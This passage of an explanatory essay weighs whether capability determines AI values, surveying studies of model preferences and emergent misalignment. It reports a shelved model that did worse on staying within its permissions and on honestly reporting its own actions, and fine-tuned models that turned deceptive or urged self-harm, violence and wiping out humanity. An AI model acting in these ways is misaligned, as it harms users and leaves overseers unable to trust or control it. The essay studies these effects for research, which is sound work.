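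This aversion to tedium grew with capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the latter was not statistically significant. Companies have no obvious reason to train models to avoid tedious work, since customers want to hand that work over, so the result gives some support to the influence claim. But the more capable models might have picked up human authors' dislike of tedium more accurately. Wang and colleagues had no access to versions of the models from before post-training, which might have shown where the preference came from.

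Each model in the study also had free time and a computer to use. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same on the study's capability index, but Gemini tended to draw mathematical patterns while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. If the index is a fair measure of capability and a pastime reveals something about final goals, this is a small counterexample to the claim that intelligence determines the utility function.

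*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers in 15 economic choice tests with the preferences implied by their play in strategic games. For the choice tests, it assumes that a model is more likely to choose an option with higher utility, but sometimes chooses at random. As with people, the same choices could imply different preferences under a different assumption about mistakes.

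Companies also test a model's conduct before releasing it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, as CNA reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company had planned to release the model in October and had designed it for more complex tasks than earlier models could handle. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other tested how it reported its own actions.

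This one case counts only against the extreme view that a more capable model always behaves better. The new model presumably had different training as well as more capability, and bad conduct can come from a misunderstanding as well as from a bad goal. Chance could also produce such a result. Suppose a company gives every new model ten unrelated tests and capability has no effect on the results. A new model then has an even chance of doing worse than its predecessor on each test, and about a 99% chance of doing worse on at least two.

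### Changing values without adding capability

Retraining a finished model comes closer to the comparison that could refute the determination claim. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training it further on a small set of examples, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. A language model played the citizens, with profiles based on US census data. Llama agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before the fine-tuning and 90.6% afterwards, so at least 17.4% of its answers changed.

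When Llama could answer freely, it named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before the fine-tuning and 30.0% afterwards, so it followed its new utilities nearly as often as its old ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the training changed the utility function and left the planner mostly unchanged, although Llama was only stating its choices.

Betley and colleagues produced a more dramatic change by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues, whose work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, named this effect "emergent misalignment".

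Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sport. Between 27% and 35% of their answers to questions outside those subjects were misaligned.

Such results could be misleading if the fine-tuning had merely made the models worse at answering, so Domingues and colleagues measured capability separately, with tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out any question on the same subject as the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no misalignment, so the content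 of the answers must have caused the effect, rather than the subject alone.

The table gives the average results. A shift of 0 means no change and a shift of 1 means the model always behaves badly, so a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. The last column is in percentage points.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
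| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Ministral's shift may partly reflect its loss of capability, but most of the other models changed their behaviour with little change in their scores. Several of them also gave more incoherent answers, which Domingues and colleagues excluded. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers, for example, fell by 26.5 percentage points. Gemma-4-31B provides clearer evidence, because its capability and coherence each changed by less than one point, yet its shift on deception alone was 0.425.

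A model and its fine-tuned copy can be about equally capable and behave very differently. If this behaviour reflects the models' goals, the claim that intelligence determines the utility function is false for language models. A defender of the claim could reply that both models have the same final goal, such as playing whatever character fits their training, and that only the character has changed. But then we could not use the claim to predict whether a capable model will be kind or cruel.

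Some evidence supports the idea of a character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning. They found several patterns corresponding to misaligned "personas", of which a toxic persona most strongly controlled emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its good behaviour.

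Domingues and colleagues report that other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single "rank-1 adapter", an add-on that adjusts a table of the network's weights by multiplying two lists of numbers. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means choosing 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The small amount of information needed to change the model's values fits Taylor's reading of the strong orthogonality thesis, in which an agent needs only a program for intelligence and a description of its goal. But this small amount may be enough only because the model has already learned from human texts how hostile people talk, so a love of paperclips might be harder to add.

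The results also show no simple effect of capability on how easily values change. Llama-3.3-70B shifted more than the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The model that hardly changed, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning may not have changed the parts that mattered. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

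Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that research on misalignment often reads too much into models' behaviour. Their concerns include vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few experiments that test causes directly. Domingues and colleagues add that the measured rate of emergent misalignment can change substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers. The benign controls make it unlikely that the whole effect is an illusion, but the exact sizes of the shifts are less reliable.

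Emergent misalignment also shows that a model's values are linked to other things it has learned. A developer who wanted only to make a model write insecure code might also make it hostile to people. These other changes seem to depend on the model's history. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Two equally capable models with different histories could therefore acquire different values from the same training.
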